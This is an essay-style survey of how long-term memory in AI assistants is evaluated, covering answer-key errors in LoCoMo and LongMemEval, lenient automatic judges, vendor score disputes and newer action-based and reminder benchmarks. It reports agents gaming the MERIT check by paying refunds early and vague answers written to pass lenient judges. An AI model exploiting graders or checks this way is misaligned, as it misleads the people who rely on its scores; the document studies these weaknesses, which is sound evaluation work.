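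penfieldlabs went through the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that most papers use and found 99 wrong reference answers, or 6.4%. Twenty-four questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that keeps track of who said what will contradict the key. Other answers contain facts that nobody mentioned. One is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty", and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search phrase for finding the stock photo, which memory systems never receive.

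Some dates in the answer key are also wrong. *Locomo-Plus* gives an example in which Melanie says she ran a charity race "last Saturday", but the key puts the race on the Sunday before 25 May 2023. A model answered Saturday. Two human annotators followed the key and marked the answer wrong, while an automatic judge that was also given Melanie's message marked it right.

If the judge always follows the key, a system that answers every question correctly from the conversation will lose those 99 points. The highest score it can get is

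(1,540 − 99) / 1,540 = 93.6%

A second check gives a similar error rate. Three annotators for *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system, found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%). They were mainly checking the judge's verdicts, so they may have missed other wrong reference answers.

Some companies nevertheless report scores above 93.6%. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) lists claims of 94.7% for Zep and 96.1% for both ZeroMemory and ByteRover. A system scoring 96.1% got credit for about 1,480 answers, which must have included at least 39 of the 99 faulty questions. Perhaps the judge was lenient, the developers corrected the key, or some of the 99 answers are more defensible than penfieldlabs thought.

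A reference answer can also be incomplete without being wrong. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade the same LoCoMo answers twice. The judge accepted 78.25% when it had only the question and reference answer to grade against, and 90.91% when it first checked each reference answer against the whole conversation. The second grading changed 211 verdicts from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. On LongMemEval, the same change raised the score only from 92.6% to 95.0%.

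The 12.7-point rise on LoCoMo probably overstates the faults in the key. Yadav's company develops the system that gave these answers, no independent human panel checked the new verdicts, and some of the newly accepted answers were still incomplete lists. But the second grading also withdrew credit from 108 answers that used Zep's stored evidence. Of 30 sampled, 25 had added a detail that the conversation didn't support, often an exact date where the speaker had said only "last week". A judge that sees only the reference answer can't easily detect such additions.

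### What turned up in LongMemEval

Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, examined questions that Grok 4.6 had failed while using Archivist, a memory product from Chanhnourack's company. One reference answer was clearly wrong and seven were debatable. The wrong one gives 15 weeks as the time between two events 81 days apart, which is less than 12 weeks.

One bad item lowers the highest score a system can earn by answering correctly to 99.8%, and counting all eight against the system lowers it to 98.4%. The real ceiling could be lower, because Chanhnourack did not look for errors in the key among the roughly 95% of questions that Grok got right. Chanhnourack also mistakenly listed a second answer as clearly wrong because it included a $500 workshop fee that seemed to have no source, then found the user's message mentioning the fee.

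### Submitting wrong answers on purpose

The judges that later researchers added to LoCoMo can be very lenient. The instructions in *ERSkill* (2026) tell the judge to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". *Cognis* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and credits the approach to Mem0. In the sample question, a user asks what they got on their last trip to Hawaii, and the reference answer is a shell necklace. A judge that followed the instructions literally would accept "a souvenir".

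penfieldlabs tested this by generating a wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions. The judge, GPT-4o-mini with the instructions from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of them, or about 967 answers. It did much better with specific mistakes, catching about 89% of wrong names and dates. The answers that fooled it were vague ones, which identified the topic but left out every detail.

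Wu and colleagues' agreement rate of more than 97% for LongMemEval's judge doesn't contradict this, because the two studies tested different things. Wu and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on answers from models that were trying to be right, and most such answers are either plainly right or plainly wrong. Other judges also do well on ordinary answers. *EvalMem* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement with people on 120 answers from LoCoMo, LongMemEval and a third benchmark. Under LongMemEval's general instructions, the judge must give no credit to an answer that contains only part of the required information. This should help against vague replies, but the 97% figure doesn't show how well it works on answers written to exploit the judge.

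Leniency matters most when two systems fail in different ways. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of LoCoMo's questions correctly. For the rest, one says "I don't know" and the other gives a vague reply on the right topic. If the judge accepts 62.81% of the vague replies, the second system gets

70 + 0.6281 × 30 = 88.8%

while the first stays at 70%. Few real systems would differ this much, but a search that finds the right conversation and misses the detail will tend to produce vague replies.

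penfieldlabs concludes that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted. That is too strong, because 63% is the pass rate for one kind of bad answer, not a margin of error on the whole test. Two systems that rarely give vague answers can still be compared fairly.

Automatic judges' errors are smaller on ordinary answers but still tend to favor the system being tested. In *REMem* (2026), the judge disagreed with people on 7 of 100 LoCoMo answers, and in 5 of those cases it accepted a wrong answer. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark that includes images, compared its judge with fixed marking rules. The judge accepted wrong answers on 5.4% of items and rejected right ones on 1.0%. Three systems dropped out of the top ten under the fixed rules, and all three had written long justifications.

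Replacing the judge can also change the gap between systems. *User as Code* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to regrade seven systems' answers, which Gemini 3 Flash had graded first. Every system's score fell by between 2 and 6 points on LoCoMo and by less than 2 on LongMemEval. The gap between two systems could therefore have changed by as much as four points on LoCoMo.

Chanhnourack found that changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models on LongMemEval. GPT-4o marked 479 of Claude Opus's 500 answers correct and 474 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers and marked 469 of Opus's and 471 of Sol's correct. The reversal came from the 30 questions with no answer in the history, where Sonnet was much stricter with Opus. GPT-4o also changed three of its 500 verdicts when it regraded Opus's answers.

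### Averages, hints and wording

LoCoMo has many single-fact questions, and systems score highest on these, which raises the average score. Yadav's results, graded against the reference answers alone, show this effect.

| LoCoMo question type | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 841 | 88.0% |
| Time | 321 | 81.3% |
| Facts from several places | 282 | 56.4% |
| Open-domain | 96 | 46.9% |
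| All questions | 1,540 | 78.2% |

With the four types weighted equally, the score would be 68.1%. Progress on the harder questions also has little effect on the overall score. The system answered 46 more of the questions that combine facts than its predecessor did, which raised its score on that type by 16 points but its overall score by only three. But equal weights would make each open-domain question count almost nine times as much as a single-fact question, so it is better to report each type separately.

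How a question is put to the model also affects the score. According to *Locomo-Plus*, LoCoMo-style evaluations state a question's type before asking it. Using the same model and scoring method, *Locomo-Plus* compared this practice with asking the question as a natural part of the conversation, without naming its type, as a real user would. Naming the type raised scores disproportionately on questions about time and on adversarial questions. A likely reason is that a model warned about unanswerable questions refuses more often, which takes no memory.

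Scoring by matching words also distorts results. LoCoMo's reference answers average 5.18 tokens, and *Locomo-Plus* found that token F1 and similar scores were highest for models whose replies were about that long.

Reply length can even make memory appear to improve. When Chanhnourack gave Grok more evidence and extra instructions on LoCoMo, token F1 for the full replies rose by 2.02 points (95% interval 1.47 to 2.50). When only the final answer line of the same replies was scored, F1 fell by 0.04 points.

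To avoid these problems, *Locomo-Plus* asks questions without naming their type and gives the judge separate rules for each type. For factual questions, the judge can sensibly give partial credit for vague answers, such as "seafood" when the reference answer is "grilled salmon". The judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. But penfieldlabs points out that the new benchmark kept all 1,540 original questions, including the 99 with wrong reference answers.

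### Zep, Mem0 and four scores for one product

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (April 2025) presented their company's memory system and compared it with rivals on LoCoMo, giving Zep a score of 65.99%. Zep challenged this score, and after a few rounds of dispute its product had four different scores. The middle two in this table come from an account by the data company Atlan (2026).

| Source of the figure | Zep's LoCoMo score |
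|---|---|
| Mem0's paper | 65.99% |
| Zep's first reply | 84% |
| Mem0's correction of that reply | 58.44% |
| Zep's corrected reply | 75.14% |

Mem0 objected that Zep had counted the adversarial questions, which the usual LoCoMo score excludes. Zep's post *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* now has a notice in which the company admits it miscalculated its first score. The corrected post says both companies exclude these questions.

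Zep also blames the low score Mem0 reported for it on how Mem0 set up Zep's software. LoCoMo's conversations are between two people, and Mem0 gave both the user role, which Zep says made its software treat them as one person with a changing identity. Mem0 also added dates to the message text instead of using Zep's date field. Both mistakes could plausibly have lowered accuracy. A third complaint, that Mem0 ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, concerns only speed.

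The corrected post says that Zep beats Mem0 by 10%. This is a relative figure, equal to about seven percentage points, because Mem0's best score was about 68%. According to Zep, simply giving the model the full history scored about 73% in Mem0's own paper, only about two points below Zep's score.

Zep and Mem0 still publish very different comparisons of their products. On LongMemEval, Zep's *Agent memory built for production* gives 90.2% for Zep and 90.4% for Mem0, while Mem0's leaderboard gives 71.2% for Zep and 94.4% for Mem0. Zep says it used the same judge and the same instructions to the answering model for both products. Mem0 warns that its leaderboard isn't a settled ranking because the scores come from different models, judges and retrieval settings.

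### How big a difference has to be

Even with a perfect key and judge, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. A 95% confidence interval estimates this uncertainty. If researchers kept drawing new sets of questions and calculating an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy. For a score p on n questions, the interval is approximately

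p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A system that answers 400 of 500 questions correctly has p = 0.8. The standard error is 0.018, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%.

The difference between two systems' scores is less certain than either score because both can vary. For a reader who has only the two totals, and they are close, the margin of error for the difference is about √2 times the margin for one score.

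| Both scores near | Margin for one score | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | ± 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 80% | ± 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | ± 2.6 points | 3.7 points |
| 95% | ± 1.9 points | 2.7 points |

Developers can do better by publishing the result for each question. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't help to separate them, so only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of questions that only the first system answers correctly and c the number that only the second does. The margin for the difference is then approximately

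1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Yadav compared MemStrata with the memory system Letta on LongMemEval, using the same answering model. MemStrata alone answered 41 questions correctly, and Letta alone answered 16. MemStrata's lead of 25 questions, or 5.0 points, is unlikely to be due to luck with the questions, because the margin of error was about 2.9 points. In Chanhnourack's comparison of Opus and Sol under GPT-4o, Opus alone was correct on 15 questions and Sol alone on 10. Opus led by 1.0 point with a margin of error of about 2.0 points, so the result is no evidence that either was better.

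LoCoMo has three times as many questions as LongMemEval, but they all come from ten conversations, so the formulas would make its scores look more certain than they are. The formulas also don't account for errors in the answer key, a lenient judge or a badly configured rival. For two systems tested on LongMemEval with the same answering model and judge, a lead of about five points is meaningful when scores are near 80%, and a lead of about three points is meaningful when they are near 95%. No fixed margin is safe when companies choose their own settings, since the four LoCoMo scores for Zep in 2025 spanned almost 26 points.

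## Whether remembered facts change what assistants do

Even with a perfect answer key and a careful judge, a question-based benchmark measures only what an assistant can tell a user who asks. Users usually want something else, such as a refund or a sympathetic reply, and then a remembered fact matters only if it changes what the assistant does. In 2026, several groups tested whether it does, using requests that depend on an earlier fact without asking for it.

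### Refunds the agent has to remember

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a test in which an agent works through short series of sessions with a simulated user. The agent has tools that read and change a database, and a program checks the database afterwards. The tasks come from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance.

Suppose a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund of $40, and the customer tells the agent not to process it yet. In a later session, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and the agent has to call the refund tool with the right amount. In the hardest version, the two agree on a different amount in between, and the agent has to use the new one.

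The test works only if the agent can't find the amount somewhere else. The program that generates each task therefore checks that the needed value does not appear in the later request or the starting database, and that no other fact in the series shares it. At first, some agents still passed by paying the refund as soon as it was mentioned, because the later session counted as a success if the money had already gone out. Mishra and Mishra now give credit only if the agent makes the change during the session under test.

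The experiments comprised 23,440 sessions with GPT-4.1, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and cost $42.57 in model fees. In the pilot, which used GPT-4.1-mini, agents without memory completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier sessions, but 83% to 100% of the others. Agents with memory completed 55% to 100% of the tasks that needed a single earlier fact, depending on the type of task and the memory design.

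Results varied more when a fact had changed. Similarity search returned the old and new values together without showing which was newer. Success with this method ranged from 30% to 95% across models and task areas, and one setup scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three runs that differed only in their random seeds. Summaries that a language model rewrote after every session did much better, at 80% to 100%, because the rewriting replaced the old value.

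In the pilot's tasks with changed facts, the search returned the correct latest value in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 (55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 68%). The true rate is probably a little above 55%, because the program that looked for the value in the agent's tool calls missed some uses, such as when the agent reformatted a number. A person who checked 100 sessions disagreed with the program on seven, all of them uses the program had missed.

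A question-based test would miss most of this gap. Recall@k would count all 55 sessions as successes, since the search found the right value. An answer score would be based on a question such as "What refund did we agree on?", which tells the agent which fact matters and only requires the agent to state it. In MERIT the agent has to notice that the refund depends on an old conversation, choose between two amounts, and put one of them into a tool call. An agent that could answer the question correctly can still fail at any of these steps.

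Some of the 25 failures might also show up in a question-based test. The transcripts include agents that picked the old value, averaged the old and new values or asked the user, and an agent that refunds the old amount may well give the same amount when asked. Mishra and Mishra didn't ask their agents the matching questions, so it is unclear in how many of the 25 cases the agent would have given the right amount.

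Claude Opus 4.8 is a clearer case of a model recalling a fact without acting on it. In a small follow-up on customer support tasks with changed facts, it completed 75% with the whole history in view, while the three models in the main study completed all of them. Opus quoted the right amount but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the new figure was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. MERIT marks this as wrong, although a question-based test would mark Opus right and a company worried about fraud might prefer what it did.

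### When an old fact needs checking

Assistants can also fail by relying too much on their memory. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) has 161 tasks in which a user returns to a service assistant over several sessions to book, order or plan something. People role-played the earlier sessions, and a language model plays the user during the test. To pass, the assistant must leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory reply, and call the right tools in the right order.

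Five models attempted each task three times. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, succeeded at least once on 78.3% of tasks and all three times on 47.8%. So on about 30% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, even with the same history.

In most failures, the agent skipped a tool call it should have made, usually one that looked up information such as the user's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues think that agents read the old sessions and assumed nothing had changed since. That is plausible, but their main results don't include a version of the tasks without earlier sessions, and agents might skip the same checks even with no history. Some of the failures also did no harm. Gemma left the database in the right state 85.5% of the time and gave a satisfactory reply 96.0% of the time, so it must have failed some tasks only because it skipped a check.

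LoCoMo and LongMemEval can't detect this fault because both treat the conversation history as the only source of truth. An assistant that says "You have a gold membership" based on a conversation in March is counted as correct. In a real service, the membership may have lapsed in April, and a good assistant would check before applying the discount. MERIT and Momento reward somewhat different uses of memory, since Opus lost points on MERIT for seeking confirmation of an old agreement, while agents on Momento lost points for not seeking confirmation.

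### Fixed memory steps and free choice

Both tests supply memories automatically. MERIT's software adds them to the agent's prompt, while Momento's software ranks past sessions by how well they match the user's message and supplies the top ones. Many real assistants instead have a search tool and must decide whether a request requires searching past sessions.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, a benchmark designed to cover both arrangements. Its test set follows 20 invented people through 25 sessions each. In 140 of the 500 sessions, the agent must answer questions about the past. In the other 360, it must do something in an application, such as a calendar or a ticket system. Most of these tasks require the agent to remember both facts about the user and how the user wants something done.

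In one task, Lauren Chen, who works on multiplayer games, asks the agent to move a pending order from her personal card to the payment method "that matches work context". Her account has three work cards, for general studio operations, live events, and a player-safety project. The right choice is the player-safety card, because months earlier she had talked about protecting moderators after someone threatened one of them, and later about building data-protection and youth-safety rules into her planning. The agent must also follow her procedure by confirming that the order is pending and checking the available payment methods before it changes anything. The task is slightly unfair because she also works on live events, although the word "SECURITY" in the order number is a hint.

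In the Scheduled setting, the software searches memory at fixed points, using the user's request as the query, and adds the results to the conversation. In the Autonomous setting, requests are vaguer, and the agent decides when to search and what to search for. It can therefore fail by never searching, as MemGPT did when it greeted users without searching its log.

In both settings, the agent's mistakes carry over into later sessions. If it cancels the wrong order in session 4, the order is still missing in session 12. This can't happen in a question-based benchmark, because the conversation history is written before the test begins.

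Qin and colleagues trained a memory manager, PraxisMem, and compared it with existing systems, including the memory built into Claude Code.

| Type of session | PraxisMem | Claude Code's own memory |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that use tools | 37.9% | 22.4% |
| Tasks that produce a file or record | 31.3% | 22.6% |
| Questions about the past | 55.0% | 15.7% |
| All sessions | 40.8% | 20.6% |

PraxisMem's overall score is almost double Claude Code's, but much of the difference comes from the questions rather than the tasks that called for action, where the lead was between 9 and 15 points. PraxisMem also had the advantage of training on the histories of 20 other invented people, which the same team had built in much the same way.

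A task session counts as successful here if the agent scores at least 75% on using the right facts and procedures, whether or not it completes the task. With the correct memories supplied directly, success on tool tasks rose to 83.9%, so most of the failures came from memory rather than trouble with the tools.

The overall results give one score per system, so they don't show how much worse an assistant performs when it has to decide for itself when to search. Measuring that difference would require the same requests in both settings, but the requests in the Autonomous setting are also vaguer.

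### An exam, a TV series and a vintage car

A remembered fact can matter in conversation even when the assistant has no tool to call. In the opening example of *Locomo-Plus*, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions. Many turns later, the user asks whether to start a popular new TV series. An assistant that remembers the exam will probably bring it up.

Each test item pairs a cue, like the remark about the exam, with a later trigger, like the question about the series. The cue reveals a cause, state, goal or value. Language models drafted the pairs, and programs discarded those whose cue and trigger were too similar in wording or meaning. This leaves little for a search by words or meaning to match. For example, "exam" and "TV series" are not obviously related. People then kept only the pairs in which a helpful reply seemed to need the cue, and the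 researchers inserted these into LoCoMo's long conversations.

The table compares scores on these items with scores on LoCoMo's ordinary questions.

| Method | LoCoMo | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full history | 71.8% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 63.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.6% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o with the best vector search tested | 45.3% | 15.6% |

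Gemini scored highest, at 26.1%. It had the entire conversation in its context window, so retrieval can't be the whole problem. The memory systems scored slightly lower than GPT-4o did when given the full conversation. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

The scoring makes the drop look somewhat larger than it is, because many LoCoMo questions allow partial credit, while the new items are all or nothing. The judge accepts a reply that acknowledges the cue or adapts to it, and rejects a generic reply that ignores it. This works well for the exam item, but other items are more doubtful. In one, a speaker is saving up for a vintage convertible and remarks months later, "Lately I've realized my happiest moments come from camping trips, not from buying things." A friend might bring up the car, or might ask where the last trip was. The second reply would fail,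 although the friend may remember the car and have decided not to spoil the mood. A low score on such items shows that models seldom mention the cue, but it is weaker evidence that they forgot it or replied badly.

### A Debussy piece on the radio

In *MemCog*, Li, Fan and colleagues at WeChat (2026) test whether a passing remark leads an assistant to recall related memories. Their test, ProactiveMemBench, has 500 short remarks about topics an invented user discussed over 20 earlier sessions. Each remark is paired with three memories the assistant should bring up.

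For example, the user says, "I heard a Debussy piece on the radio this morning." The expected memories are a piece the user is practising, the teacher who helps with the user's tone, and the user's Wednesday practice, which also includes Debussy. The system may return up to five memories, and its score is the share of the expected memories that it returns.

The best memory system, the researchers' own MemCog, found 59.5% of the expected memories, only three points more than a model with the full history, which found 56.5%. Mem0 and A-Mem were far behind, at 37.5% and 32.8%.

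The rival systems were told to identify the memories that the remark should trigger. They were also given worked examples and the kind of connection to look for, such as a habit or an emotion. The test therefore measures whether a system can find associations when asked, which is useful, but not whether it would look for them on its own.

A comparison within MemCog comes closer to that. MemCog's standing instructions tell the model to explore memory whenever a person, place or topic might connect to something stored. Removing these instructions lowered the score from 59.5% to 44.9% on ProactiveMemBench, but only from 89.8% to 89.5% on LoCoMo. A developer who used only LoCoMo would see almost no effect from the instructions.

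Human checkers accepted 98.4% of a sample of items after confirming that the expected memories followed from the history. They weren't asked whether a user would want the assistant to mention those memories. Someone who mentions Debussy might enjoy one connection but find three too many, and the users are invented, so they can't be asked which they would prefer.

### Four months with a diary companion

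*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who chatted regularly with Luke, an AI diary companion running on GPT-4.1-mini, between November 2025 and February 2026. They held 1,872 sessions and rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7. The software picked one of seven memory setups at random for each session. All seven gave Luke a summary of past conversations. One gave nothing more, and the other six added the full history, part of it, or passages retrieved from it.

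| Measure | Summary only | Summary and full history |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from existing memory benchmarks | 19.7% | 70.1% |
| Replies that showed memory when a user gave a cue | 23.6% | 22.2% |
| Satisfaction, in standard deviations from a user's own average | +0.02 | −0.04 |

More memory greatly improved the answers to benchmark questions but didn't make users happier. This is the study's best-supported result, because users were randomly assigned to setups and the comparison covered 1,270 rated sessions. Memory may still be useful, since even the most limited version of Luke had a summary that probably covered the main points of a user's life.

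Explicit references to earlier sessions were also less common than benchmark designers might expect. Sumida and colleagues used a language model to find them, and people checked each one, confirming 147, or about one for every 73 user messages. The user brought up the earlier session in 73 of the confirmed cases, usually with a remark such as "As I mentioned before", and Luke did so unprompted in 66. Memory was used more often than this count shows, because the search looked for explicit signs and would have missed any silent use.

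The researchers turned 72 of the user-cued moments into a test. In one of them, a user says they will relax with the music Luke recommended the other day. With the full history available, the model replied that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind, but named no music. When asked directly which artists Luke had recommended, the same model with the same history listed Bruno Mars, Ryuichi Sakamoto and several more.

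Over all 72 moments, the model answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts, but its ordinary replies included only 7.9% of those facts. MERIT lacks this matched comparison. The 71-point gap exaggerates the problem, though, because Luke was instructed to reply in one or two sentences, which leaves little room for facts. Even the researchers' example of an ideal reply names just one artist. The fairer figure is the 22.2% of replies that showed any memory of the topic, which is still low given that users had just mentioned it.

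The main difficulty was using the facts rather than finding them. In one experiment, an extra step wrote out the relevant details before the model replied. This step found the right details in 48 cases, but the reply left them out in 37 of those. Using a stronger model helped more than adding the step. With only the summary, GPT-5.5 showed memory of the topic in 53.4% of its replies, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

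Direct questions can favor the system that shows less memory in ordinary conversation. With Mem0 supplying the memories, GPT-4.1-mini answered only 41.5% of the direct questions, far fewer than with the full history. But 58.3% of its ordinary replies showed memory of the topic, more than twice the share with the full history. Perhaps a few short extracted facts are easier to work into a reply than months of transcript.

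### Cued recall, volunteered callbacks and satisfaction

Sumida and colleagues examined whether Luke's memory mattered to users in the 48 rated sessions, from 16 people, in which a user had given a memory cue. Satisfaction was higher when Luke's reply showed memory of the topic, with a correlation of 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between satisfaction and accuracy on direct questions about the same facts was only 0.03.

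For callbacks that Luke volunteered, the correlation was −0.05, based on the 64 of 66 confirmed cases that came from sessions with usable ratings. Some callbacks were welcome, as when Luke wished one user a safe trip to Sapporo and the user was delighted that it had remembered. But another time, Luke asked how the user's "little superhero" had got on that day, and the user replied that they had just had a serious fight with their wife. Users continued with Luke's topic in only 19 of the 64 cases.

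It would be easy to conclude that people like an assistant to remember when they give it a cue and don't care when it volunteers something. The sample is too small for that. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r from n cases is

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

For r = 0.29 and n = 48, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.53, so the true correlation could be strong or practically zero. For r = −0.05 and n = 64, it runs from −0.29 to 0.20. The two intervals overlap, and a standard test of the difference between the correlations gives p ≈ 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The interval formula also treats every session as independent, although some people contributed several. When the researchers allowed for differences between users, the link for cued recall had p = 0.082.

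The two correlations also measure different things. The 0.29 comes from comparing sessions in which Luke picked up a cue with sessions in which it missed one. The −0.05 comes from comparing volunteered callbacks with each other by how accurately they matched past conversations. Most were accurate, and only three of the 70 originally flagged were made up, so accuracy varied too little to show much of a relationship with satisfaction. Neither correlation comes from comparing a session with a callback to the same session without one, which is the comparison a developer would want.

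There was also no control over when Luke remembered. A user in a good mood may write a fuller, clearer cue that is easier to pick up, and would have rated the session highly anyway. The user who had fought with their wife was unlikely to give a high rating whatever Luke said. Each rating also covers a whole session, and the callback was only one message in it.

A sample like this can still show that an event happens and roughly how often, and it can suggest what to test next. Luke brought up the past unasked, users often ignored it, and some callbacks were badly timed. The eight badly timed callbacks in rated sessions coincided with satisfaction about half a standard deviation below the user's average. Eight cases are too few to show that bad timing lowers satisfaction, but they are a good reason to run an experiment that randomly switches volunteered callbacks on and off. In 2021, crowdworkers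 rated a bot's references to earlier topics, but they were playing characters, so the past it brought up was not their own.

### The aim still comes from the present request

These tests do measure whether an assistant uses remembered facts without being reminded of them. MERIT's customer never states the amount, and the user tempted by a TV series never mentions the exam. But the assistant needs memory only to fill in the amount of the refund the customer wants, or to choose the card when Lauren Chen wants to change how she pays. An agent with no aims of its own could get full marks on both tasks if it understood each request and searched its store well.

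The items about goals in *Locomo-Plus* come a little closer to testing whether memory changes what an assistant does. In one, a person is saving for a convertible, and a good reply may well mention that long-term goal. But the judge checks only whether the reply reflects the earlier remark. An assistant pursuing the goal might have looked for cars in the months between the remark and the reply, but it can't do that in this test.

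Luke's unprompted mentions of remembered facts look most like initiative, because nobody asked about Sapporo. But Luke was replying to a message and had been instructed to chat like a friend, and wishing someone a safe trip doesn't advance any plan. Tests of reminders and delayed tasks go further, because the agent has to act on a user's aim some time after the user sets it.

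## Experiments on intentions to be carried out later

In 2026, several groups built tests in which an agent learns of something it should do later and must do it at the right time without being asked again. They borrowed much of the design from psychologists who study prospective memory in people.

### Event cues, time cues and Virtual Week

The cue for carrying out an intention can be an event or a time. A tenant who means to ask about the notice period when the landlord calls has an event cue, while someone who takes medicine at nine in the evening has a time cue. An event may bring the intention to mind by itself, but with a time cue the person usually has to remember to check the clock. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, trace this distinction to early work that includes a 1990 paper by Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel. They add that success depends on how much attention people can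 spare from what they are doing.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu et al., 2026) uses a four-stage model that Matthias Kliegel and colleagues published in 2002: forming an intention, keeping it, initiating it and executing it. Suppose a user tells an agent to share some slides once they are approved. The agent has to recognize this as something to do later, remember it during other work, notice the approval, and send the slides. A discussion of revisions might remind it of the slides too early. People can also make mistakes after the last stage. The paper cites a 2012 study of people who repeated things they had already done.

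Virtual Week, which Peter Rendell and Fergus Craik published in 2000, uses a kind of board game to test whether people remember to do things later. Each circuit of the board is one day. Players deal with everyday events as they move around it and have to remember to carry out various delayed tasks. Researchers have used it mainly to study aging and clinical impairment.

### A cello in the trunk

TriggerBench (Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tests reminders in ordinary chat. One scenario is based on Yo-Yo Ma leaving his cello in the trunk of a taxi in 1999. A user on the way to a lesson mentions that their cello was too big for the back seat and went in the trunk. The conversation moves on, and half an hour later the user says they have arrived. The assistant should then mention the cello.

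Many scenarios have three versions. In the clean version, the user only announces the arrival. In the second, the user also asks whether to buy flowers for the teacher, which could distract the assistant from the reminder. In the third, the driver has already reminded the user, so the assistant should not repeat the reminder. Without the third version, a model could get full marks by always giving reminders, even when they aren't needed.

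Zhang and colleagues wrote 82 scenarios by hand and had a language model produce more, for a total of 488 scenarios and 1,265 tasks. The scenarios cover forgotten objects, deadlines, rules that users set for themselves, interrupted work, and security checks that a programmer has temporarily turned off. To check the tasks, they required GPT-4.1 to give the right reminder when it saw only the early remark and the trigger, and to fail when it saw only the trigger. The second requirement matters because a model can safely guess "don't forget your things" whenever someone leaves a taxi, even if it never saw the early remark.

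The table shows how often models did the right thing in conversations averaging about 2,500 tokens.

| Model | Clean trigger | Competing request | Should stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

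GPT-5.2 at high effort almost never missed a clean trigger, but it gave a reminder in 56% of the cases where it should have given none. Reasoning raised its score with a competing request by 27 points while the rate of needless reminders stayed about the same, so the gain didn't come just from giving more reminders.

The system prompt probably encouraged those needless reminders. In all but the coding scenarios, it instructed the model to watch for "an object left somewhere they might forget", an approaching deadline, a rule about to be broken, or an unfinished task, and to treat a heads-up as better than letting the user forget. This list nearly matches the benchmark's own categories. Zhang and colleagues describe the behavior as spontaneous, but the models were following a standing instruction to remind people. The scoring is also a little strict, since a quick "Got your cello?" after the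 driver's warning would probably count as a failure.

### The same conversation with a question at the end

For 440 of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues also wrote a matching factual question, such as where the cello is. The model answers it after the same conversation and under the same system prompt. The coding scenarios have no such question because the researchers couldn't find a natural way to ask one.

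They then lengthened the conversations by inserting unrelated dialogue before the trigger. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the factual questions correctly at every length up to 100,000 tokens. Its reminder rate fell from over 90%, when the conversation contained little besides the early remark and the trigger, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The rate for the reasoning version of Qwen3 fell from 96% to 44%.

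GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newer GPT-5.2 did much better. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, GPT-5.2 at high effort responded correctly to 92.6% of clean triggers, compared with 51.2% for GPT-4.1. Even if GPT-5.2 answered every factual question correctly at that length, it would score only about seven points lower on reminders than on facts. With a competing request, it gave 78.3% of the reminders.

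The factual question also helps the model more than the trigger does, because it names the cello. In 94% of the scenarios about objects and similar changes, the early remark and the trigger share no significant words. The two are more obviously related in the scenarios about rules. In one, a user sets a $50 limit on takeout orders and later asks to order an $85 sushi platter. GPT-4o still gave about 90% of the reminders in the rule scenarios at 100,000 tokens. It could act on a very old remark if the trigger was clearly related to it, and its failures were mostly in connecting remarks that had no obvious link.

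These conversations, including the assistant's side, were written in advance. Models gave more reminders when they wrote their own reply to the early remark, so the main results may understate how often they would give reminders in a real chat.

### Why search misses the moment

A memory system that searches by similarity depends on the same kind of link. In one scenario, the user mentions a yearly anniversary toast at exactly 4:45 PM. Later, at 4:35, the user says they have been "buried in reorganizing my camera files" and asks the time. A-Mem and Mem0 searched for memories similar to this message and found notes about photography. The model gave the time but didn't mention the toast.

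Zhang and colleagues ran the memory systems with GPT-4.1 and compared them with the same model reading the whole conversation.

| Method | Clean trigger | Competing request | Should stay silent | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% | 60.0% |
| Mem0 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| A-Mem | 51.0% | 23.0% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
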